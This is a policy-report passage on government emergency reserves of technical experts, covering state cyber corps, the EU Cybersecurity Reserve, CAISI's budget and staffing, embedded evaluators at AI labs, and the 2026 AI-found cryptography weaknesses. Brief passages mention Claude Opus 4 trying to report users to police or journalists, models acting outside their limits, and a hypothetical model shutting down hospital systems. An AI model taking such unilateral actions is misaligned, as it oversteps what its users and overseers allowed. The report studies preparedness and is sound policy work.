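The corps was cheap to run. When the state took full control of it in 2016, the state hired one part-time manager to handle testing, vetting and agreements with the state police and the National Guard. The corps later had a goal of 200 members, according to the National Governors Association (2020). Under the Michigan Legislature's *2017 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2017), the state can train volunteers and cover their travel and living expenses on a deployment.

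But Stateline's *Michigan governor signs volunteer cyber corps bill* (2017) reported that the corps had not deployed once in three years. Only a governor's declaration of a cyber emergency could activate it, and there had never been one. Michigan had tested and vetted the volunteers, but ordinary attacks on towns and schools did not meet the condition for using them.

The Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017) made it easier to deploy volunteers by letting the state's technology department send them without a declared emergency. An organization that has suffered an attack can ask the department for "rapid response assistance." Each volunteer has to accept a deployment in writing and may decline for any reason. The corps, which the State of Michigan now calls MiCyberCorps, offers help to governments, schools and businesses throughout the state.

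Ohio put its Cyber Reserve under the adjutant general, who commands the state's National Guard. Ohio's secretary of state had promoted it as an election security measure ahead of the 2020 vote. The Reserve first deployed on February 17, 2021, after a ransomware attack on the state government, according to the Sentinel-Tribune. (Ransomware locks a victim's files, and the attackers demand payment to release them.) The law creating the Reserve had passed 16 months earlier, and about 40 people had joined, the Ohio National Guard (2021) said. A spokesperson credited the reservists and a Guard team with making the network secure again, but the state kept the details confidential.

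By June 2022 Ohio's reservists had gone on only two missions. GCN (2022), a trade publication, attributes the low number to the rule that the governor must activate them. Ohio also had trouble recruiting in less populous areas, where it wanted the same ten-person teams as everywhere else.

Ohio has since made it easier to ask for help. Local governments can call the Ohio Cyber Integration Center at any hour, and its services include activating the Reserve, according to the State of Ohio's *Ohio Comprehensive Cybersecurity Plan* (2025). The state also runs a yearly exercise. The University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Cyber Guardian trains cyber professionals at UC's Digital Futures* (2026) describes four days of simulated attacks on critical infrastructure, with participants from the National Guard, industry and state agencies.

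Attacks were common in these years, but governors often called the National Guard instead of a civilian corps. ExecutiveGov cites a count by Third Way, a think tank, of 41 cases since 2018 in which the Guard supported states' cybersecurity. Ransomware accounted for 23 of them, and 15 of those attacks hit local government agencies or public school systems, the kinds of victims that civilian corps are supposed to help. The Guard appeals to governors because they already know how to call it out and can order its members to go.

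### The EU buys help in advance

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which consists of services from private security companies, including some that the EU books in advance. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. The EU's 2025–2027 funding program allocates €36 million to cyber incident response and reporting, including the Reserve, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

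ENISA mainly vets companies, which are then responsible for the quality of their staff. A company has to show that:

- its people are competent and independent
- it has done similar work for public authorities or critical industries
- it can work in the languages a country requires
- its responders hold security clearances if a country asks for them

ENISA also checks who ultimately owns the company, and excludes it if the owners come from an ineligible country.

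When a hospital or power company is under attack, only its national cyber authority can request help from the Reserve, and the authority must first do what it can with its own resources. The request has to describe the likely damage, the help needed and what the authority has already tried. ENISA must reply within 48 hours, but the responders may arrive later, because the act requires only that companies be able to provide their services "within a short timeframe."

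The EU pays cybersecurity companies to set aside time for emergencies. If none occurs, it can use that time for exercises, training or other preparation, so it still gets something for its money.

Most of the work so far has been preparation. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) counts 145 services in 2025 under the Reserve and the support program that preceded it. Of these, 129 were preparedness services, including 75 penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. The other 16 were retainers for incident response. Responders helped with four incidents, three under the older program and one under the Reserve. The Reserve became fully operational only at the start of 2026, so its single case in 2025 is weak evidence about demand.

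ENISA still needs its own staff to run the Reserve, and it has had trouble keeping them. It has four regular posts for this work and fills most of the other jobs with contract staff, whose employment ends when the project's funding does. ENISA reports that these terms make it hard to recruit senior people and that the team spends a lot of time replacing those who leave.

### Eleven weeks before an election

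The Reserve's first deployment was to Moldova. Because Moldova is outside the EU, the deployment needed approval from the Council of the EU, where member governments vote. The Council approved the deployment on July 14, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026). Moldova's parliamentary election was then 11 weeks away, and Russia was widely expected to interfere.

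ENISA had no contract in place to help Moldova. Its normal purchasing procedure takes about eight months, and longer if a company fails the ownership check and the process has to restart, according to the contract notice (ENISA, 2026). ENISA instead used an emergency procedure to negotiate with companies without an open competition. ENISA's *Annual List of Contractors 2025* (2026) lists the Spanish company GMV as the winner of the Moldovan contract, worth €115,300. The Reserve deployed in September, according to ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support*.

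Without the emergency procedure, help would probably have come months after the election. The EU had created a reserve to avoid such delays, but it works only for countries that the existing contracts cover.

On election day, September 28, attackers flooded Moldovan websites with traffic. Pup reports in *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* that the authorities responded by blocking an entire web-hosting platform, which took about 4,000 sites offline. Pup considers the deployment a turning point for EU policy and credits the Reserve with helping to protect critical infrastructure. The Reserve's contribution is hard to check because ENISA does not disclose which services the Reserve provides or who uses them, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*.

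ENISA used the same emergency procedure to seek help for Ukraine, which had suddenly lost support from another source. Four companies bid, but ENISA closed the competition without choosing any of them, possibly because Ukraine was not yet eligible for the Reserve. The Council admitted Ukraine in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

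The table compares the two state corps with the EU's Reserve.

| | Michigan | Ohio | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who responds | Volunteers | Volunteers under the adjutant general | Companies under contract |
| Size | Goal of 50 members, later 200 | About 40 members in 2021 | Incident response for 27 member states and Moldova in 2025 |
| Who sends them | Originally the governor; since 2017 a state department | The governor | ENISA, at a national authority's request |
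| Known use | None in the first three years | Two missions by June 2022 | One incident in 2025 |

In Michigan and Ohio, the main obstacle to using the reserves was that a governor had to approve the call-up, even when the victim was a small town. In Moldova, the obstacles were political approval and a missing contract. The small numbers therefore do not show that the experts were unwilling or incapable. Still, a reserve that is almost never deployed learns little about its own weaknesses, and its members may lose interest. Exercises help, as does the EU's practice of having the same companies test a country's defenses when there is no emergency.

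### Technology executives in uniform

The US Army tried another way to use industry experts in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and put them in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year, mostly advising it on how to adopt new technology.

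Critics pointed out that some of these companies sell to the military. Palantir was already a major Army contractor, and within days of the ceremony the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. The Army replied that the four would not share information with their employers or work on projects that could benefit themselves or their companies financially. Some critics also resented the rank, which career officers usually need more than 15 years to reach.

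The Army's answer is reasonable for officers who give general advice on recruiting or training, but it would work less well in an AI emergency. If an OpenAI model failed inside a military system, an officer from OpenAI might know the most about it and have the clearest conflict of interest. The Army would have to decide beforehand whether such an officer could take part, perhaps by explaining the model to the investigators without a say in their conclusions.

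Detachment 201 was also not designed for emergencies. Its members are reserve officers, so the Army can legally mobilize them, but they serve 120 hours a year, about three weeks of full-time work. The military's yearly screening for "key positions" could remove an executive whose company would need him in a national crisis.

### When the attack hits the members' employers

Volunteers can usually leave work to help a town whose computers have failed, because their own employers are unaffected. But an attack on many companies at once keeps security experts at their own companies, much as a pandemic keeps nurses at their own hospitals. When Estonia was attacked in 2007, the targets included banks, which employed some of the people best able to help the government.

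Suppose a reserve has 40 members at 40 different companies. An attack on one company would make at most one member unavailable, but a flaw in software that 30 of the companies use could make 30 members unavailable just as requests for help increase. The reserve's managers could estimate this risk in advance by asking members where they work and which major systems their employers rely on.

Michigan's law lets volunteers decline to go. This is fair to people who serve without pay, and it probably makes their employers more willing to let them join. But the state cannot know how many will come. Ordering them to go would not solve the problem, because it would take defenders away from companies under attack, some of which may run hospitals or power lines.

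The way a reserve organizes its teams can make volunteers less available during an attack. Michigan has considered grouping volunteers by industry instead of region, since they can do much of the work remotely. A team from the health industry would know hospital systems well, but an attack on many hospitals would keep its members at their own jobs. Teams drawn from several industries would have less specialized knowledge but would be more likely to be available.

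Contracts give the EU a firmer claim on people's time, but a company can promise the same responders to several customers. In 2025, ENISA's contractor for cybersecurity services in Austria, France, Germany and Luxembourg was Airbus Protect. Another company, Reversec, covered Denmark, Finland and Sweden. These companies may have enough staff for several countries at once, or partners who can help, but in an attack across Europe, all of those countries and the companies' private customers would need help on the same day.

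The *Cyber Solidarity Act* requires ENISA and the Commission to rank competing requests by the severity of the attack, the importance of the victim, the possible harm, the risk of the attack spreading to other countries, and the effort the country has already made. If two requests rank equally, a member state comes ahead of an EU institution or a country outside the EU. In a Europe-wide attack, Moldova and Ukraine could therefore be placed behind any of the 27 member states with an equally ranked request.

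## How much AI expertise governments employ

Until a reserve arrives, a government has to rely on the experts it already employs. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined, in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, whether the US government could detect and respond to threats from AI. In the United States and Europe, much now depends on four government bodies:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
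- The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the makers of large general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The AI Security Center belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive US government networks.

### Money and people

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's fiscal 2025 funding at $10 million to $20 million. The range probably reflects a second $10 million that a federal technology fund promised in 2024. Agencies usually have to repay that fund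 within five years, so the money was closer to a loan than a budget increase.

The British institute started with about $134 million and was due to receive $88 million for fiscal year 2026. The EU AI Office started with about $54 million and had more than 100 experts by late 2025. Some of them presumably work on law and policy, since the office also enforces rules.

CAISI's budget limits its size. Egan and colleagues estimate that an AI specialist would cost the government about $342,000 a year, which is a $190,000 salary plus 80% for benefits and overhead. At that price, $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI may have more staff if it pays them less or borrows some from other agencies, but it is probably much smaller than the EIS, which has about 87 officers.

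The NSA's budget and staff numbers are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people its AI center could spare in an emergency.

### Competing with the companies on pay

NIST's budget request for 2025 listed a salary of $164,000 for its best-paid job in AI evaluation. In November 2025, OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity, for a job on its evaluation team. Egan and colleagues point out that people who can design good tests for an advanced model can also help to build one, which pays better. Even the $190,000 salary they propose for CAISI is below OpenAI's range.

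Salary is only part of the difficulty in hiring AI experts. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, also blames slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. A researcher whose savings are mostly shares in an AI company may mind having to sell them more than the lower salary.

Many people want to work on AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowships, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It is unclear how many of them could diagnose a failing model.

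CAISI can get around some of these limits by working with outsiders. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Egan and colleagues suggest also recruiting through the research centers that outside organizations run for the government. Staff at these centers can see sensitive data that ordinary contractors cannot.

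Experts can run a benchmark immediately in an emergency, but it helps less when a model fails in a way nobody has written a test for. The government then needs people who can work out what to look for.

### Access to unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release, and they have also given the British institute early access. In September 2025 both companies reported that the two institutes had found weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. Anthropic said the institutes had also helped it improve its security, its monitoring of risks and its response plans. A small government team with access to a large company's models can evidently find problems the company has missed.

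All of this depended on the companies' consent, and Egan and colleagues found that cooperation was uneven. Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with the government in the documents they published with their newest models at the time. One leading developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

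Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. In 2025, Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists when testers encouraged it to take initiative. Other companies' models sometimes did the same, but those companies had not announced it.

By August 2026 the US government had a new voluntary program for testing AI models, and the NSA had a key role in it. The agency wants access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the program. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would check on them.

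The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that refuse. The makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Permission to test a model may not be enough to investigate an accident. An expert can test a model just by giving it tasks. But to find out why a model shut down a hospital's computers, the expert needs the records of what it did, which either the company or the hospital holds. Governments should arrange access to such records before an accident, because a company's lawyers are likely to be most cautious just after one.

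### Who is in charge of CAISI

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became CAISI's acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

The White House has taken a larger role in managing CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the center. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. A White House official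 attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that officials could change or play down CAISI's findings to suit the AI industry. CAISI had already stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports.

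For emergencies, the second group has a reasonable case. The slowest step in the HealthCare.gov rescue was the decision to ask for help, and experts who already report to the White House can warn it sooner. But moving three senior people could weaken a center that may have only about 30 people. Secrecy also keeps the results from hospitals, companies and foreign governments that may be using the same model.

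It is also unclear who would make the decisions in an emergency. In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). If a dangerous model appeared tomorrow, CAISI's staff might have to call Clayton, Kratsios, Cairncross, Lutnick or Raman. The government could write a one-page list of who decides what at almost no cost.

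### The first week after an alarm

The table estimates what each body could do within a week, judging from its powers and resources.

| | Test a model | Examine an incident | Advise leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Yes, if it has access | Only if those involved share their records | Yes, with direct contacts in the White House |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, on the same condition, with a much larger budget | Only if those involved share their records | Yes, as part of the government |
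| EU AI Office | Perhaps; it can demand access, but a formal demand may take longer than a week | It can demand documents, and companies must report serious incidents | Yes, within the Commission; national ministers need their own advisers |
| NSA AI Security Center | Probably, including tests that use classified information | Best placed if foreign hackers are involved | Yes, through defense and intelligence officials |

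Testing for a known danger is the easiest of these tasks because the experts can prepare for it. The American and British institutes could also divide the work, since their governments agreed in September 2025 to deepen the two institutes' partnership.

Any of the four could brief a minister on the first day. The advice would be much better if someone had already tested the model, so a government that can test quickly can also advise well. The American and British institutes are weakest at examining incidents, and more staff would not fix that without access to the records.

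### What a larger CAISI would buy

Egan and colleagues divide preparedness into three capacities. The first, situational awareness, means knowing what new models can do and what risks follow. They want CAISI to be the government's center of technical knowledge and to lead its work on AI risks, while other agencies contribute what they know about weapons, disease or power grids.

Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a new danger appears. A federal regulation typically takes two to three years. The Trump administration wrote its 2025 AI Action Plan in six months, but in that time the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore propose playbooks that match each kind of danger to the legal powers the government already has, so that officials don't have to look for them during a crisis. The playbooks would need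 regular updates, unlike the government's 2016 plan for major cyber incidents, which went eight years without a substantive revision.

Incident response means containing the damage and learning from what happened. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, held two exercises on AI incidents in 2024 with companies and other agencies. The US government also had a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks, but its members served part-time and it could not compel companies to give evidence. It completed three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with full-time members and subpoena power.

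They also want Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year. That is about six times its current budget, but only about 0.05% of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. Of the total, $34.2 million would go to staff, $20 million to contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million to computing.

| Proposed CAISI staff | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| Experts on particular risks | 35 |
| Evaluation and AI scientists | 20 |
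| Information security specialists | 10 |
| Liaison with companies, agencies and other countries | 10 |
| Operations and legal | 10 |
| Leadership | 5 |
| Other | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

The 35 experts would include ten on cyberattacks, ten on biology, ten on Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five on other foreign threats. The plan is sensible for an organization that tests models all year, but it sets aside no posts for emergencies. If 20 AI scientists worked around the clock in three shifts, only six or seven would be on duty at a time.

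CAISI could turn these people into a standing corps by copying the EIS rule that emergencies come before ordinary work. It would also have to decide which tests to drop while they were away, and AI companies would probably keep releasing models in the meantime.

A year after the proposal, CAISI's allocation is still $10 million.

### Whether the United States is losing expertise

In early 2025, nearly everyone at CAISI's predecessor had probationary status and was therefore easy to dismiss, according to the Hyperdimensional newsletter article *On the US AI Safety Institute*. When the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the legal publication Lawfare warned of an AI talent shortage. The mass dismissal that would have emptied the institute did not happen.

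Other agencies were exposed in the same way. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that about a quarter of AI-specific federal job listings were posted in 2024 or later. Many of the people hired through those recent listings were still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025. Firings and resignations eventually shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000.

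The cuts also reached CISA, which would have an important part in any AI emergency. The agency lost roughly a third of its staff, and in August 2026 House Democrats asked GAO to find out what it could no longer do (DiMolfetta, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, 2026). Thousands of technologists have left the government, according to an article on the federal chief information officer's departure (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, 2026).

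The US government has started to rebuild some of its workforce. CISA was preparing to expand hiring by June 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (2026), and the Tech Force has been growing. Neither necessarily replaces the people who knew how to evaluate an advanced model.

Concern about the shortage extends beyond Trump's opponents. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately. The America First Policy Institute says the government has been "dangerously behind on AI" for years and wants Congress to give CAISI more money and protect its work from political turnover.

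The same institute also provides an argument for staying small. It thinks a small team of well-informed analysts could have predicted many of today's trends, such as the growing demand for energy, years in advance. CAISI and the British institute's work on safeguards also supports this argument, because a few good testers with early access helped improve the safeguards, which a larger group without access could not have done. A small institute is also easier to staff with excellent people when the government cannot match private pay, and outside companies can supply some of the tests.

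This argument works well for situational awareness but is weaker for an emergency that lasts several weeks or involves several models at once, because a team of about 30 would soon be exhausted. A small team also suffers more when its leaders leave. CAISI's budget has stayed at about $10 million since 2024, while its workload has grown and its leadership has become less stable. The clearest staff losses have been elsewhere in the government.

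### Where former chief AI officers go

Federal agencies also have chief AI officers, who oversee how their agencies use the technology. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, followed 27 people who had left these posts. For most of them, the job reinforced the career they already had.

The finding is tentative because it covers only 27 people, but it suggests that these posts are unlikely to turn many officials into AI specialists. An officer's ability to help in a crisis probably depends mostly on their work before taking the job. A former officer who started out as an engineer might help diagnose a faulty model, while one who started out as a manager might be more useful for getting the engineers building passes and logins, which past emergencies suggest is also valuable.

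The officers' council coordinates the government's adoption of AI. Egan and colleagues consider national security a separate job and want a different group of agencies to handle it. That seems right, since an officer whose agency depends on a faulty model will be busy keeping the agency running.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the people best placed to notice an emergency work for neither a government nor an AI company. Wasil and colleagues proposed placing auditors inside AI companies. Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding independent evaluators in AI laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

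On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

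OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators could save a government a lot of time because they already know the companies' systems and may see trouble before anyone outside does. But they work under agreements with the companies, and a government cannot call them into service. Officials who intend to rely on them should find out now whether the evaluators may warn a ministry directly about an urgent danger or must first let the company review what they say.

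Governments could also double count experts who already work inside AI companies. METR has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if both companies' models failed in the same week, it might have nobody to spare for a government investigation. The six people inside Anthropic would be the obvious experts to ask about an Anthropic model, but reassigning them would leave the company without its most independent observers during the emergency.

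### The staff that new laws would need

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and any bills already introduced will have to start again when a new Congress takes over in January.

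The proposals would require different numbers of staff. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator should have less to enforce. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its regulator would need enough testers for the companies' busiest months. With too few, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

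The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives a rough idea of the cost. Placing six evaluators at each of five companies would take 30 people, who at $342,000 each would cost about $10.3 million a year. That is slightly more than CAISI's whole budget, and it excludes the regulator's other costs, such as lawyers and computing.

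Evaluators at the companies could be the start of a standing corps. They would work with advanced models every day, and the regulator could move some of them to a company in trouble. The regulator would have to ensure beforehand that one company's evaluators were allowed to see another company's secrets.

The regulator would compete with CAISI, the NSA, METR and the AI companies for the same kind of people. Hiring METR's staff would give the government more experts without increasing the number in the country. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which would give the regulator some time to recruit and train new people. That may not be enough, judging by how long some disaster medical reservists waited for the government to finish hiring them.

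## How governments handled AI emergencies in 2026

Two episodes in 2026 tested how quickly governments can respond to problems caused by AI. In the summer, the White House was dealing with AI companies whose models had acted outside their limits. In November and December, officials had to respond after AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates.

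### Two discoveries in one week

The cryptography news was confusing because two separate discoveries became public within days of each other.

Anthropic published the first on November 30, in four papers on lattice cryptography. This method hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a key and very hard without one, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, uses lattices in two of its "post-quantum" standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which should withstand future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model found a new attack on the mathematics behind both, but the attack is far too slow to use.

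The second discovery concerns cryptography in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 16 | Anthropic shows its lattice results to outside cryptographers | Lattice |
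| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its papers, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group publishes a first assessment | Lattice |
| December 2 | The NSA tells operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster | Secret |
| December 3 | NIST says it has assessed Anthropic's results and still trusts its standards | Lattice |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is new and valid | Secret |
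| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement | Secret |

Governments had some warning that AI could do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

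### Who checked the lattice papers

The first published check came from outside government, from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 experts. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes the members as independent, but the panel signed its assessment collectively and did not give their names or employers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is not an emergency. The attack becomes relatively powerful as *n*, the size of each building block in the lattice, increases. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get their extra strength from using more blocks. At the sizes used in practice, the new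 attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> (a 302-digit number) quantum operations.

The group published its assessment 14 days after it received the results. It may have finished earlier, because it published on the same day as Anthropic's papers. The experts used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate its cost.

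Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits also responded quickly, publishing *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) one day after the papers. NIST (2026), whose reviewers work for the government, announced its verdict after three days. But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had also shown its results to the US government before publication, so NIST may have had much longer than three days.

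The panel did its job well, but it isn't an on-call reserve. Anthropic chose which cryptographers would see the results early, and no government summoned them. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, so someone will have to repeat the assessment.

### What the NSA knew before its notice

The NSA had been in contact with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for weeks before it warned the public. Reuters reported that all three paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Jerusalem Post). Unnamed sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November.

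If the request to Anthropic was a response to the secret weaknesses, the NSA knew about some of them between 32 and 62 days before December 2. This estimate is rough because the findings Anthropic published in July could also have prompted the request.

The British government learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Government cryptographers in one or both countries presumably checked it, but neither agency has said who did so or how long it took. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office endorsed the NSA's assessment within a day of the notice (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

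The episode began when the companies found the weaknesses and chose to report them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information can settle whether it did. If it did, the episode is little evidence of how fast the agency's staff can check something unfamiliar.

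The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant AI-backed code-breaking result, which would make the early warning less dependent on goodwill. It is also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, which seems more likely to slow a response than speed it up. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) points out that the companies employ researchers from around the world, and foreign staff could lose the right to continue work they had started. Outside reviewers might need clearances too, and getting one takes months, while the review group needed two weeks.

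OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian replies that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

### A fast warning that few people could interpret

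The NSA told operators to list the cryptography they use, identify equipment they cannot update and remove several unapproved methods. It did not say which methods the discovery affected, or whether its notice was related to Anthropic's papers. The NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

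Experts had to guess the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had singled out. The same day, he concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA, another common system, was affected as well. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the notice to the lattice papers, an understandable mistake that Whitehouse corrected a day later.

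NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, did not clear up the confusion. Soghoian points out that its short statement names no algorithms and appears to address only the published research. Meanwhile, bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

The NSA had a reason to say little, because attackers would know where to look if it named an algorithm. But if Valsorda's unconfirmed inference is right, a foreign intelligence service could have drawn the same conclusion just as quickly, and the silence mainly kept ordinary organizations uninformed. The agency could at least have said on December 2 that the lattice papers were a separate matter, which would have revealed nothing about the secret discovery.

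Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST as the government's main voice. As he understands it, those already briefed are sworn to secrecy. A reserve could include an agreement about what its members may tell the public, which would be easier to negotiate before a crisis than during one.

### Why cryptography is a favorable case

Governments have employed cryptographers for decades, and the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. As a result, nobody had to recruit a team or get it security clearances in October. The British government also had a trusted partner and a secure channel for receiving the details. Few countries have all of this. CAISI, with perhaps 30 people, has nothing comparable for investigating a faulty AI model.

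A mathematical result is also relatively easy to hand over, because an expert can check a proof without seeing the model that found it. Anthropic and OpenAI could present their discoveries as responsible research. An accident involving a model is harder to investigate, because the evidence may belong to a company that fears a lawsuit.

NIST had prepared the remedy in advance, issuing its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. In June 2026 President Trump gave the most important federal systems until 2030 to switch the keys that protect data and until 2031 to switch digital signatures. The NSA could therefore tell people to carry out an existing plan faster. If an AI model starts to behave dangerously, no replacement is ready, except perhaps an older model.

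The agencies could also spend weeks on checking and consultation because the attack was not under way and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Taking weeks would be far too slow if a model were already causing harm.

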